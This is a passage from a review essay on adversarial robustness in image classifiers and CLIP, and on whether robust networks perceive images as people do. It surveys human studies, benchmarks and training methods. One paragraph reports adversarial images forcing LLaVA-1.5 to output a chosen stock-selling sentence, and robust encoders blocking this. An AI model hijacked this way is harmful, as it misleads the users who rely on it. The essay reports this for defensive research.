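People seem to recognise objects reliably, yet Guo and colleagues found that the neurons behind this ability respond to tiny changes in an image. Some later stage of the brain might correct the errors, or human perception might be less stable than it seems. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the second possibility in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*.

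Researchers commonly assume that small changes to a picture don't alter what people see in it. Random perturbations with an $\ell_2$ size of up to 30 leave human recognition intact. That limit is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, but ten times the limit of 3 that researchers often use to train robust networks. A perturbation of size 30 is enough to shift every pixel value by about 20 brightness levels out of 255.

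The researchers used four ResNet-50s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In one experiment, a program altered each picture to make the network give any wrong answer. In another, it pushed the network's answer towards a chosen category, such as from dog to crab. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

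Perturbations designed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at a budget of 30. Those designed on the network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 caused about 90% of people's answers to no longer match the original category. In the targeted experiment, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending the picture with a photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect. The disruption was about the same for any viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

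Stronger adversarial training was not always better. The network trained at a budget of 1 was a much poorer guide to human perception than the one trained at 3, and the one trained at 10 needed somewhat larger perturbations than the one trained at 3 to produce the same effect. The network trained at 3 also worked on pictures unlike its training data. People chose the intended category for 55% of pictures from the internet and social media and 70% of images that began as pure noise.

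People were still harder to fool than the robust networks. To make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues tested the perturbations on a second robust network, trained the same way from a different random start. People needed perturbations about twice as large to be misled as often as this network.

The large budget makes the finding less surprising. Guo and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who showed that an $\ell_2$ budget above 20 is enough to change what people see by pasting a new object into the picture, without using a model. A budget of 30 is therefore large enough to draw a small crab. The participants also had to choose one of nine animals, so an answer of "crab" does not prove that they saw a convincing crab. Some of the images that began as noise were unconvincing.

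This objection weakens the claim that human vision is fragile, but not the comparison between networks. Perturbations from the robust networks led people to the intended category, while those from the ordinary ResNet-50 did not, even though it had the same budget and classifies clean photographs more accurately. Whether a web-scale model would do as well as the robust networks is unknown, because all the guide networks in this study were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet.

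### Perceptual manifolds

People recognise only a tiny fraction of all possible images as cats. Salvatore and colleagues compared this with the set of images that a network confidently calls a cat, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class:

$$\text{PM}_c = \{x\in[0,1]^D \;:\; p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $x$ is an image with $D$ pixel values, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. To sample from this set, a program starts with random noise and changes the pixels to raise $p(c\mid x)$, stopping as soon as it exceeds 0.9. The researchers collected up to a million such images for each class and measured the number of independent ways in which the images varied.

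Their main measure is the participation ratio:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions, the independent directions that together account for all the variation. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. For images, a low ratio means the pixels vary together in a few patterns, and a ratio near $D$ means they vary almost independently.

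These are the approximate results, with natural images of the same kinds of object or scene for comparison:

| Model | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Ratio for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 | 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 |
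| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 |

CLIP gives no fixed class probabilities, so the researchers instead required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between image and caption. The resulting images all look like noise, whether the caption is "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters, and the participation ratio is about the same for both kinds of caption. Training on 400 million captioned images evidently did not stop CLIP from matching meaningless images very strongly to meaningful captions.

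### Why a larger manifold makes attacks easier

A set that extends in more directions leaves fewer directions in which a point can be far from it. In a room, a random point is usually closer to a large sheet of plywood than to a long wire, because the sheet extends in two directions and the wire in only one. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise for a simplified manifold, a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space with $D$. The expected squared distance from a random image $x$ to the ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ is:

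$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}(x,\mathcal{E})^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The ellipsoid can often match a point's position in the $d$ directions along which it extends, so only the other $D-d$ directions contribute to the first term. The second term applies when the point lies beyond the edge of the ellipsoid, whose typical radius is $R$.

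For CIFAR-10 images, the first term is about 510 when the ellipsoid has 10 dimensions and 2 when it has 3,060. In the researchers' simulation, which includes the second term, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. If the images that a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, almost any picture is close to one of them, so an attacker can reach one with a small change.

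The pattern held in 18 real CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and their manifolds lay further from random images. Across the networks, the distance from the truck manifold to photographs of other objects closely tracked its distance to random images.

 

Recognisable samples appear only where the participation ratio is lowest. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, people can make out a horse, a dog and a deer in the samples for those classes, which have ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios range from about 1,400 to 3,000, and none of the samples is recognisable. On ImageNet, samples from the most robust networks begin to show textures and parts of objects.

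The sampling method may overstate the number of dimensions. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies in all $D$ directions, and sampling stops as soon as the network is confident enough. If a tiny change is enough, the sample keeps almost all of the noise's variation. A high participation ratio may therefore partly be another measure of how easy the network is to attack, rather than an explanation of why it is.

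The comparison also depends on the threshold used for CLIP. Photographs typically score only about half that threshold against a simple caption, so an ordinary photograph of a bedroom would fall outside CLIP's manifold for bedrooms. The figure of 135,000 dimensions describes images that match a caption far better than real photographs do. Noise can still score this highly, which is a clear failure whatever the exact number of dimensions.

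### Human-like or only smoother?

Robust networks rely more on coarse structure than ordinary ones do, and people find coarse shapes easier to interpret than pixel noise. Images optimised on robust networks might therefore be recognisable just because they are smoother.

Feather and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels while they created metamers for an ordinary AlexNet. In simplified form, with $x_{i,j}$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the penalty is:

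$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]$$

The smoother metamers were easier to recognise, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained AlexNet, so smoothness explains at most part of the benefit. The test is imperfect because the penalty also made the metamers match the network's activity less closely. Adversarial training also improved the metamers of most speech-recognition networks in the same study, so the benefit is not limited to images.

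Gaziv and colleagues' targeted perturbations are harder to explain by smoothness. A smooth perturbation could make a dog harder to recognise, but smoothness alone would not make people answer "crab". The robust network must have captured some features that people use to identify a crab. A stronger test would be to smooth an ordinary network's perturbations and show those to people too.

Salvatore and colleagues provide contrary evidence. In natural images, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones, while in samples from standard networks, patterns are equally strong at every scale, as in white noise. Samples from networks made robust by adversarial training are closer to natural images in this respect. But their main directions of variation match those of natural images barely better than chance, even for the most robust networks.

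Robust networks most plausibly share some features with people, but not the full boundaries of human categories. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training images. It does not directly constrain answers to images further away, so two robust networks can still disagree there with each other and with people. Researchers test this directly with controversial stimuli, which they design to expose such disagreements.

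### Web-scale models under attack

Scale has not made models resistant to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used projected gradient descent to alter the pictures shown to two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Both models became less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on clean pictures, but its accuracy fell less under attack, especially with larger perturbations. The model that was more accurate on clean pictures was therefore less robust, though the comparison cannot show why because the two models differ in design and training.

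Both models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, and the developers of most of those systems keep the weights secret. Without the weights, an attacker cannot compute gradients and has to design the perturbation on another model or search by trial and error. Such attacks are usually weaker, so a failed one is weak evidence that the system is robust. Orhan's billion-image network, for example, seemed fairly robust until it was tested with an attack that took more steps.

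Adversarially trained networks do much better under strong attacks. Reznik and colleagues tested Swin-L, a robust transformer with 197 million parameters, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It classified 79.7% of the clean photographs correctly, and 62.3% under a strong set of attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most four brightness levels. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy under such attacks is zero. The attacks still succeeded on more than a fifth of the photographs that Swin-L had classified correctly.

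## Do more robust classifiers agree more closely with people?

Adversarially trained networks differ widely in robustness. Under the same attacks, Swin-L keeps 62.3% accuracy and a robust ResNet-101 keeps 42.2%. Experiments with controversial stimuli suggest that Swin-L agrees with people no more often than the ResNet-101 does, although it should if robustness led a network to categorise images as people do. People tend to agree with robust networks over ordinary ones, but they show no preference for the more robust of two robust networks.

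### Making two models disagree

Ordinary photographs are a poor way to choose between two accurate models, because both usually give the same answer as people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, made images on which two models confidently disagree, and asked people what they saw. A person can't agree with both models, so every such image counts against at least one of them, and may count against both. In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte gives the example of an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, but that looks like nothing to people.

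To make one of these images, a program needs a score for how strongly the models disagree. Suppose the aim is for model $A$ to find class $y_a$ in image $x$ and for model $B$ to find class $y_b$. In its simplest form, the score is:

$$c(x) = \min\left\{p_A(y_a\mid x),\; p_B(y_b\mid x)\right\}$$

Here $p_A(y_a\mid x)$ is the probability that model $A$ gives to class $y_a$. The score is the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it is high only when both are high. If $A$ gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and $B$ gives "horse" 0.7, the score is 0.7. The program starts with random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues used a version that also requires each model to give the other's class a low probability, because their models could give high probabilities to several classes in the same image, or to none.

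In their first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to appear in 720 controversial stimuli and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The researchers scored nine models by how well their probabilities correlated with each person's ratings. The best three models classified a digit by how well they could reconstruct it or how probable the image was for each class. A network adversarially trained under the $\ell_2$ norm came fourth. One trained under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the ordinary classifiers did significantly worse.

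Robust networks did better in the second experiment, which used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 60 people. JEM, a model that learns both to label images and to estimate how probable they are, predicted the ratings best. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s came next, ahead of every ordinary classifier. On the controversial stimuli alone, Golan and colleagues found no significant difference between JEM and the robust networks. On ordinary photographs, the best model was a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. No model reached the human ceiling in either experiment.

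When a robust model disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to side with the robust model. But Reznik and colleagues note that the images were often unrecognisable when two robust models disagreed. Such images expose a fault in both models but reveal little about where they place the boundary between a cat and a horse. Classifiers learn to tell classes of object apart, and their training rarely includes pictures with no object. Testing the boundary requires images that people can assign to one class or the other.

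### Searching an image generator

Reznik and colleagues obtained images of this kind in 2026 by searching the output of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The generator turns a list of numbers into a picture that usually contains something like an object. The search program generates a batch of pictures and runs two classifiers on each, looking for pictures that the first confidently assigns to one category, such as lion, and the second to another, such as race car. It then repeats the process with numbers close to those that produced the strongest disagreement. Changing the generator's input instead of the pixels themselves keeps the search from ending in noise.

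The researchers used four classifiers, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L). The four classifiers form six pairs. There are 56 ways to assign the two classifiers in a pair different categories from the set of eight, which also included golden retrievers and container ships. The researchers made three images for each combination of pair and assignment, for a total of 1,008.

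Sixty participants judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two categories that the classifiers disagreed about and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They could take as long as they liked. These are the results for each classifier on the 504 images that targeted it:

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean photographs | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
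|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

None of the four classifiers differed significantly from the 50% expected from guessing between two categories. The human ceiling was 85.0% to 86.8%, depending on the classifier's set of images. Reznik and colleagues estimated it by predicting each person's choice from the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the same image.

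The classifiers scored low even on images that people did not find confusing. On images where all ten participants gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. On judgments that participants called certain, agreement ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%, while the human ceiling was above 92%.

A second measure also took confidence into account. For each participant, the researchers ranked the $n$ judgments from least to most confident, then gave each rank a plus sign for one category and a minus sign for the other. They did the same for the classifier. With $r_i^{(h)}$ and $r_i^{(m)}$ for the signed ranks of the person and the model on image $i$, the score is:

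$$\text{SRCS} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{(m)}\, r_i^{(h)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2}$$

Matching choices raise the score, conflicting choices lower it, and confident choices count most. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, slightly but significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

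### Is the test rigged against the models?

A model that categorised images as people do could have scored well, even though the search program looked for images on which each classifier contradicts another. Reznik and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They replaced the real judgments with simulated ones that followed the preferences of one classifier, and made the simulated participants disagree with one another about as often as real people did. That classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images that targeted it.

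The four classifiers could not all have scored highly, although any one of them could have. On every image, the two targeted classifiers choose opposite categories, so each participant agrees with exactly one of them. The four scores must therefore average about 50% however people answer, even if one counts only unanimous images. This average is not evidence that robust classifiers in general are unlike people.

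Participants did not side with either classifier significantly more often in any of the six pairs. The most uneven split was 57.9% to 42.1%. If greater robustness brought closer agreement with people, participants should have sided with Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L over ResNet-101.

### Images that target other models

Measuring a robust classifier's overall agreement with people requires images that were not made to target that classifier. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on images made with the other three, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, agreed with people significantly more often than ViT-B/16 and Swin-L did.

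They also tested 17 other robust ImageNet classifiers that had not been used to generate the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so each seems to have its own peculiarities, as the networks' metamers also suggested, rather than sharing a single set of boundaries that differs from the human one.

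Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion by Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system might have its own adversarial weaknesses, but nobody can run such a search on an individual to find them. Comparing people with the 17 other classifiers mostly avoids this problem, since the search targeted neither. However, several of the 17 are versions of Swin or ConvNeXt, the same designs as two of the targeted classifiers, and might share some of their weaknesses. That would make the images harder for these classifiers than for people and could account for part of the 14-point gap.

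More robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. The 17 classifiers' accuracy under a hundred-step attack ranged from 42.3% to 64.4%, but it did not correlate significantly with agreement. Neither did their accuracy on clean photographs or their number of parameters. Across both measures of agreement, the estimated correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 classifiers, a correlation must be about 0.5 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate one.

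All 21 classifiers were adversarially trained for the same budget and norm, so the results may not hold for other kinds of robustness. The published results, including the supplement, contain no ordinary ImageNet classifier and no web-scale model, so the study doesn't show whether adversarial training brought these classifiers closer to people than ordinary training would have, or whether scale does better. CLIP might also agree with people about two thirds of the time on these images, or much more often. The images and human judgments are public, so a first comparison would need no new participants.

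These participants also had to pick one of two categories, which limits what their answers mean. Golan and colleagues let people say that an image contained none of the classes. If all ten people here chose "lion", they may have seen a lion, or just something slightly more like a lion than a race car. The result still shows that people share a preference the classifiers lack.

### Why robustness leaves the boundaries free

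The region around each photograph in which adversarial training controls a classifier's answers is very small. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the largest perturbation of a 224-by-224 colour image has an $\ell_2$ length of:

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, so the robustness requirement covers only about the first 5% of that distance. A classifier's answer has to change somewhere between a picture of a lion and a picture of a race car, and the requirement allows that change almost anywhere along the way.

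This also helps explain why classifiers with higher robust accuracy do not necessarily agree more closely with people. When robust accuracy rises at a fixed perturbation budget, the classifier resists attacks on more photographs, but it does not necessarily resist larger changes to each one.

Training with a much larger budget would cover larger image changes, but it creates another problem. Golan and colleagues describe "invariance attacks", in which a person edits an image within the budget until it shows a different class. A model trained to ignore every change of that size would still predict the original class. Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers as an alternative, because these models learn what images of each class look like as well as how to tell the classes apart. Whether they produce more human-like boundaries at the scale of ImageNet is still untested.

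### How robust are classifiers now?

Robust accuracy has improved a lot since 2017, when the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same strong set of attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images attacked with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with half that budget, Swin-L had the highest robust accuracy of the 21 classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested, at 62.3%.

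Robustness still lowers accuracy on clean images. The 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's catalogue are on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean photographs than ordinary models with the same architecture. The ten most robust average 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model.

Much of the recent progress has come from scaling up adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe the leading method as adversarial training on large numbers of images from a diffusion model. They improve it by also training the classifier's representations to resemble the diffusion model's. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or extra optimisation when classifying an image, because attackers who adapt to such defences often break them.

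In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images. Their smaller transformer reached a robust accuracy of 71.31%. A larger one, trained for five times as many passes through the data, reached 74.97% and was also more accurate on clean images.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far such scaling could go. They adversarially trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. For generated images of a given quality, they described the loss as:

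$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Higher-quality generated images lower $E$, so the researchers could also estimate the result for perfectly realistic ones. Once the images are good enough, the most efficient way to use more computation is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

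Bartoldson and colleagues used these curves to choose their settings and trained a network that reached 73.71%, a record at the time. But the curves level off near 90% even with perfect images. Matching their estimate of human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times the computation used for their best network. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates so far from one family of networks, and a better architecture or training method could change it.

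### When an attack also changes what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation, because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Attacks had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified these images.

On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, clearly less than for the clean versions. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the level where the curves flatten.

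The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one rater with high confidence, named the original class. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Some of these had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. The attack had apparently put a different object into these images while changing no pixel value by more than 8 brightness levels.

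Robust accuracy therefore understates how well the network matches people. Without the invalid images, its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. However, the 280 or so shared errors make up only about a tenth of the network's failures. The image was still valid in 72% of all the failures, so an attack that fools even a very robust network usually leaves the original object recognisable to people.

These images also lie within the budget, where adversarial training does control the network's answers. This may be why some of the network's errors on them resemble people's, while classifiers and people disagree so often on the BigGAN images. But the two studies use different networks and kinds of image, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

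The human test was small, and its raters knew what the study was about. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8 brightness levels can obscure more than it would in a large photograph. The attacks targeted the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure people's own robust accuracy, which would presumably be lower against attacks designed for them. Since the raters saw no attacks on less robust networks, the test cannot show whether shared errors become more common as robustness increases.

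## Does combining the two routes, or training on human judgments, work better?

Most of the robust networks that researchers have compared with people were trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and most of the web-scale models had no adversarial training. Testing a model that has had both web-scale data and adversarial training is a better way to learn what robustness adds to scale. After adversarial training, CLIP agrees with people more often about which images look alike, but hardly more often about which objects belong together. Training on people's judgments can raise agreement further on the task those judgments came from, but a version of CLIP tuned this way is still as easy to attack as the original.

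### Making CLIP robust after training

Adversarial training multiplies the cost of each step, so the first robust versions of CLIP started from the finished model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compare two ways of doing this. The older method is TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023. It turns each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into a short description $t_k$ and trains the image encoder $f$ to match attacked photographs with the right one. With $g$ for the text encoder, which stays fixed, the loss on an image $x$ of class $y$ is:

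$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}}, \qquad s_k(x) = \cos\left(f(x),\, g(t_k)\right)$$

This loss depends only on the 1,000 ImageNet descriptions, so training can distort CLIP's representations of everything else. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore propose a method without labels or text, called FARE. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the new encoder to give an attacked image the representation that the original gave the clean one:

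$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}\; \left\lVert f(x+\delta) - f_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\rVert_2^2$$

In each step, the program runs ten rounds of search for the perturbation that moves the representation furthest from its original position, then adjusts the weights to bring it back. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would encode clean images exactly as the old one did, and other systems built on CLIP could use the new encoder without retraining.

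The researchers applied both methods to ViT-L/14, the largest vision transformer among OpenAI's original CLIP encoders, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They attacked every model with a budget of 4/255:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, budget 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
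| TeCoA, budget 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, budget 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE, budget 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it uses, but loses up to 19 points of clean accuracy on the other datasets. FARE loses 6 to 12 points on those datasets and is just as robust as TeCoA at the larger budget.

Both methods take little compute. Two passes through ImageNet cover about 2.6 million images. Each image needs ten attack steps and one model update, for a total of about 28 million steps. OpenAI trained CLIP by going through 400 million images 32 times, which is 12.8 billion steps at one per image. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used in the original training.

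They also put the robust encoders into LLaVA-1.5, one of the question-answering models that Fox and colleagues attacked. With the original encoder, an attacker made LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks, in all 150 attempts. With either encoder trained at 4/255, the attacker never succeeded.

### Adversarial training from the start

Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet adds robustness but doesn't make the training data more varied, since the images are all ordinary photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead adversarially trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on up to a billion captioned web images. Earlier robust models had at most about 200 million parameters.

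To limit computation, the researchers did most of the training on shrunken images with attacks of one or a few steps, then finished with a short stage on full-size images and stronger attacks. They first tested this on a smaller transformer trained only on ImageNet. Shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels across cut the computation to a quarter, while clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 73.0% and robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%.

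The billion-parameter model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under a standard set of strong attacks with a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, according to figures Wang and colleagues released with the model. Scale therefore helps adversarial training a good deal, though *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) found that extra computation improves it less than it improves standard training.

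A second model, ΔCLIP, keeps CLIP's ability to classify from descriptions alone. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained it from the beginning on attacked web images, with both original and model-written captions. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. ΔCLIP correctly classifies 74.8% of clean ImageNet photographs and 60.0% under attack, while the comparable OpenAI model scores 76.6% on clean photographs and 0% under attack.

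Two points of clean accuracy would be a very small loss for that much robustness, but the comparison favors ΔCLIP because it is a larger model trained on more images. ΔCLIP also does much worse than OpenAI's model on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (46.1% against 77.5%). An open version of CLIP without adversarial training scores about the same as ΔCLIP there, so the gap may come from the training data.

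Training on varied data makes robustness carry over to new kinds of images. On photographs of car models, ΔCLIP's accuracy falls only from 91.7% to 88.0% under attack. The accuracy of the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 falls from 63.8% to 12.7%, even though it scores respectably on ImageNet.

One observation suggests that attacks on these models have to work partly through what people can see. The researchers adversarially trained a version of LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its encoder, then attacked it to make it output a chosen sentence. With a large perturbation budget of 16/255, parts of the sentence seemed to appear in the picture as visible writing. This is based on a few sample images, and nobody measured how often people could read the writing.

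### Does a robust CLIP agree more with people?

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of what robustness adds to a web-scale model. It compares CLIP models with robust versions of the same models on BAPPS, the collection of distorted image patches, and on NIGHTS. In NIGHTS, people see a computer-generated picture and two variations of it, which may differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or the number of objects, and choose the variation that looks more like the original. The model's choice is the variation whose representation has the higher cosine similarity to the original's.

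None of the models in this table learned from human similarity judgments. The attacks change the original picture by at most 4/255 to make the model choose the other variation. The ImageNet scores for ViT-L/14 come from Schlarmann and colleagues.

| Image encoder | Version | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 66.1% |
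| ViT-B/32 | FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 55.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 74.1% | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 71.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 62.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP | 81.7% | 0.0% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | FARE | 87.2% | 65.4% | 73.2% | 70.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | TeCoA | 89.1% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 75.2% |

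Every robust version agrees with people more often than the model it came from, by 3.4 to 7.4 points on NIGHTS and 5.0 to 8.4 on BAPPS. Croce and colleagues treat each BAPPS comparison as having one right answer, while Kumar and colleagues gave credit according to how many people made the same choice, so their BAPPS scores are not directly comparable.

TeCoA raised ViT-L/14's NIGHTS score by 7.4 points and left its ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. This is evidence against the explanation that robust models match perceptual judgments better just because they are less accurate. That explanation was possible because Kumar and colleagues found that highly accurate classifiers match perceptual judgments less well than moderately accurate ones.

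The gain might also come from the extra training on ImageNet rather than from the attacks, although this is very unlikely for FARE. Its new encoder starts as an exact copy of the old one, so without perturbations the loss would start at zero and training would have nothing to correct. But random perturbations might have worked as well as worst-case ones, since Croce and colleagues did not compare the two.

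The size of the gain depends on the starting model. DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer trained without captions, already agrees with people on 90.2% of NIGHTS comparisons, and FARE raises this only to 90.9%, though it raises DINO's BAPPS score from 71.5% to 74.4%. Larger encoders do no better on these datasets. ViT-L/14 has the lowest scores on both before adversarial training, and its robust versions also score lower than those of the smaller encoders on NIGHTS.

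Robustness varies across these tasks. Under attack, the robust CLIP models score 14% to 29% on BAPPS, below the 50% expected from guessing. The two copies of a patch often differ very little, which may be why a small change to the original can reverse the model's choice.

Croce and colleagues report odd-one-out results on THINGS for one encoder design, ConvNeXt-B. Standard CLIP scores 50.7%, the FARE version 51.2% and the TeCoA version 48.1%. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and people score about 67%. FARE's half-point gain could easily be chance. FARE made CLIP much better at judging how images look but barely changed how well it groups objects by meaning, and TeCoA, the supervised method, may have made that grouping slightly worse.

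Robust versions of CLIP also produce recognisable pictures, which non-robust web-scale models fail to do. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed its pixels until its representation matched a photograph's. Standard CLIP gave noise, while the robust versions gave pictures with the right subject, colours and layout, and sometimes legible text, although the representation contains only 640 numbers. Different random starts mostly changed small details, such as shifting the position or flipping the picture left to right.

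No participants judged these pictures, so they don't prove that people would recognise them. The researchers instead used a different network, DINO, to compare them with the original photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.43 for the FARE pictures and only 0.07 for the standard CLIP pictures. Standard CLIP can also produce meaningful pictures when the search optimises many randomly shifted and recoloured views of the image at once, but the pictures from robust models were still clearer. Standard CLIP evidently contains visual features that people would recognise, but an unconstrained search first finds features that people cannot see.

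Croce and colleagues report neither kappa nor shape bias for these models, and the main tests of ΔCLIP cover recognition, captioning and question answering. This leaves open whether a robust CLIP makes more human-like errors. There is some reason to expect that it would, since blurring the test images made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like, and adversarial training also makes networks rely less on fine detail. This would be easy to test because the models and the human answers in the model-vs-human benchmark are public.

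### Tuning models on similarity judgments

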